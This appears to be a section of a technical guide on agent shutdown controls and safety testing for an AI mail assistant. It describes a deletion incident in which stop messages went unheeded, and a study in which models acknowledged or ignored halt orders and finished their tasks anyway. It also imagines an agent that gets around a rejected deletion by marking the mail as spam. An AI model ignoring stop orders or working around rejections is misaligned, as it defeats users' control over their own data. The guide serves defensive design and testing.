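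OpenClaw therefore also recognises stop phrases in code. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases such as "stop" and "please stop" that abort a run when the user sends them as a separate message. Version 2026.2.24, released just after the incident, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). Yue had sent both, so the harness had probably passed them to the model as ordinary text.

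The match is strict, so "Stop, those are my tax records", which is not on the list, would go to the model. Background processes are also a problem, because OpenClaw's instructions are to ask the agent to kill them. A stop button avoids both problems if it also ends every process the agent started.

The model may keep working even when the message to stop arrives promptly. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a harmless server check and sent an order to halt partway through. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs. In the 20 runs where the order came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but finished the task first. When it came in a tool's output, they never mentioned it. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs under the same conditions.

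These are old models, and newer ones may stop more reliably. The same study also tested a harness that ended the loop as soon as the halt marker appeared in a tool result. With six models, the harness stopped all 120 runs, whereas the models stopped on their own in only 28 of 120. The harness stops every run by design, since the model never gets another turn, but it covers only actions that pass through the loop.

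*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for shutdown controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop and that the agent cannot tamper with. For the mail assistant, a stop button could work like this:

1. The button sets a flag that no tool can change.
2. The harness cancels queued messages and pending approvals, then the active run. OpenClaw likewise cancels queued messages first so that they cannot restart the work.
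3. A layer in `wrap_tool_call` checks the flag immediately before each tool runs and refuses the call if the flag is set.
4. The harness ends any shell commands and background processes.
5. If something is still deleting mail, the user revokes the assistant's access to the mail account.

The layer in the third step should be innermost, inside both the gate and the retry layer, so that it checks the flag after an approval and before every retry. A check only in `before_model` would miss the remaining calls in a response the model has already written. Even the innermost check cannot interrupt a single call that deletes 212 messages, so the tool should delete in small batches and check the flag between them.

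Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the effects of the agent's actions where necessary. If the agent has deleted newsletters, this means restoring them from the bin, which is easier if the log lists their IDs.

### Testing the whole stack

LangChain recommends testing each layer separately before combining them, but such tests cannot find faults that arise only when layers interact. The developer also needs to test the complete assistant on a disposable mailbox, with the same layers in the same order as the real product.

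The developer can force a compaction by lowering the trigger until it fires in the middle of a clean-up. The test then sends a neutral phrase such as "continue" and checks whether the rule is in the next request and whether any mail disappears. Each run should have its own summary, because several continuations of one summary are not independent. If *n* independent runs produce no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so it takes about 300 clean runs to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. The developer should also run this test with the gate switched off, since a working gate can hide a register that has stopped working.

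In the next test, the developer rejects a deletion, forces the harness to clear or summarise the rejection, and tells the assistant to continue. The messages should still be in the inbox. The developer should also check whether the assistant asked for the same deletion again or got rid of the messages another way, for example by marking them as spam.

A restart test kills the harness at three moments. The first is while an approval is pending. After the restart, the request should still be there with the same arguments. The second is after the mail server has sent a message but before the harness has saved the result. The message must not go out twice, which is a risk because LangChain resumes from the last recorded state. The third is just after the user has pressed stop. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), version 2026.9.2 resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart,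 so a developer should check that a task the user has stopped is not treated as eligible.

After every test, the developer compares the log with what actually happened, using the mail server's own records. For tools behind the gate, every action on the server should have one approval and one matching log entry, and no rejected action should appear there. Different mismatches suggest different faults:

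| Mismatch | Likely cause |
| - | - |
| The server carried out an action that nobody approved | A tool missing from the gate's list, or another route such as a shell |
| The server carried out a rejected action | A condition that changed during the pause, or answers in the wrong order |
| The server carried out an approved action twice | A retry, or a second answer to a request that still appeared as pending |
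| The log contains a proposal twice | A layer outside the gate that writes before the pause |
| The server carried out an action that the log lacks | A log in the agent's state that a rollback or retry discarded |

Tests should check the assistant's actions as well as the final state of the mailbox. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) proposes examining the whole sequence of actions, including whether each one stayed within its limits and whether the agent reached its goal through valid steps. An assistant that deleted the right 212 newsletters without asking would fail, even though the inbox ended up correct. The developer should repeat these tests after adding, updating or reordering any layer, because changing one layer can break another.
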